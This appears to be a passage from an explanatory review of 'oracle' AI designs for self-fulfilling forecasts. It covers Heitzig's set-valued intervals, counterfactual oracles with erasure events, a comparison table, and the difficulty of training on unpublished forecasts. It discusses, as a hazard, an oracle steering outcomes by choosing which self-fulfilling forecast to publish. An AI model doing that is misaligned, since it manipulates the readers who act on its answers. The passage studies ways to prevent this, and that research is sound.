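Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, criticises the counterfactual approach more directly, because a forecast for a world where nobody reads it doesn't describe the world its reader is in. But there can be several self-consistent forecasts for the same question. Suppose a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 might each prove accurate if published, so an oracle that picked one would decide the startup's chance of success.

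Heitzig's solution is to publish a set of values instead of a single number. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers acted on all or any part of it. Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest such set, so the oracle has nothing to choose. If the answer must be an interval, and readers respond to a range no more extremely than to the single values in it, the interval runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from that outcome. For the company, the interval is 10 to 17.5.

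| Method, for a company with m = 10 | Forecast | Profit once investors have read it |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual oracle | 10 | 13 |
| Two counterfactual oracles, separate erasure events, ε = 1/100 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Heitzig's interval | 10 to 17.5 | between 13 and 17.5 |

The smallest set can still leave out important possibilities. In Heitzig's version of the startup example, the chance of success is 0.4 without a forecast, and repeated forecasting lowers it to 0.1. The smallest set therefore includes 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9, so the founder wouldn't learn that a confident forecast could also have come true. A wider set that includes every self-fulfilling value runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and the founder would learn very little from it.

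Both 2026 proposals require an estimate of how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Heitzig leaves open how to make this estimate, since only the published forecast has an observed outcome. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately created examples of self-fulfilling forecasts to the training data. Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome, so training on such data doesn't determine whether the oracle will later take its influence into account. Hiding a few forecasts at random would supply one of the missing cases, the outcome when nobody reads the forecast, but collecting each example would again take about 1/ε episodes.
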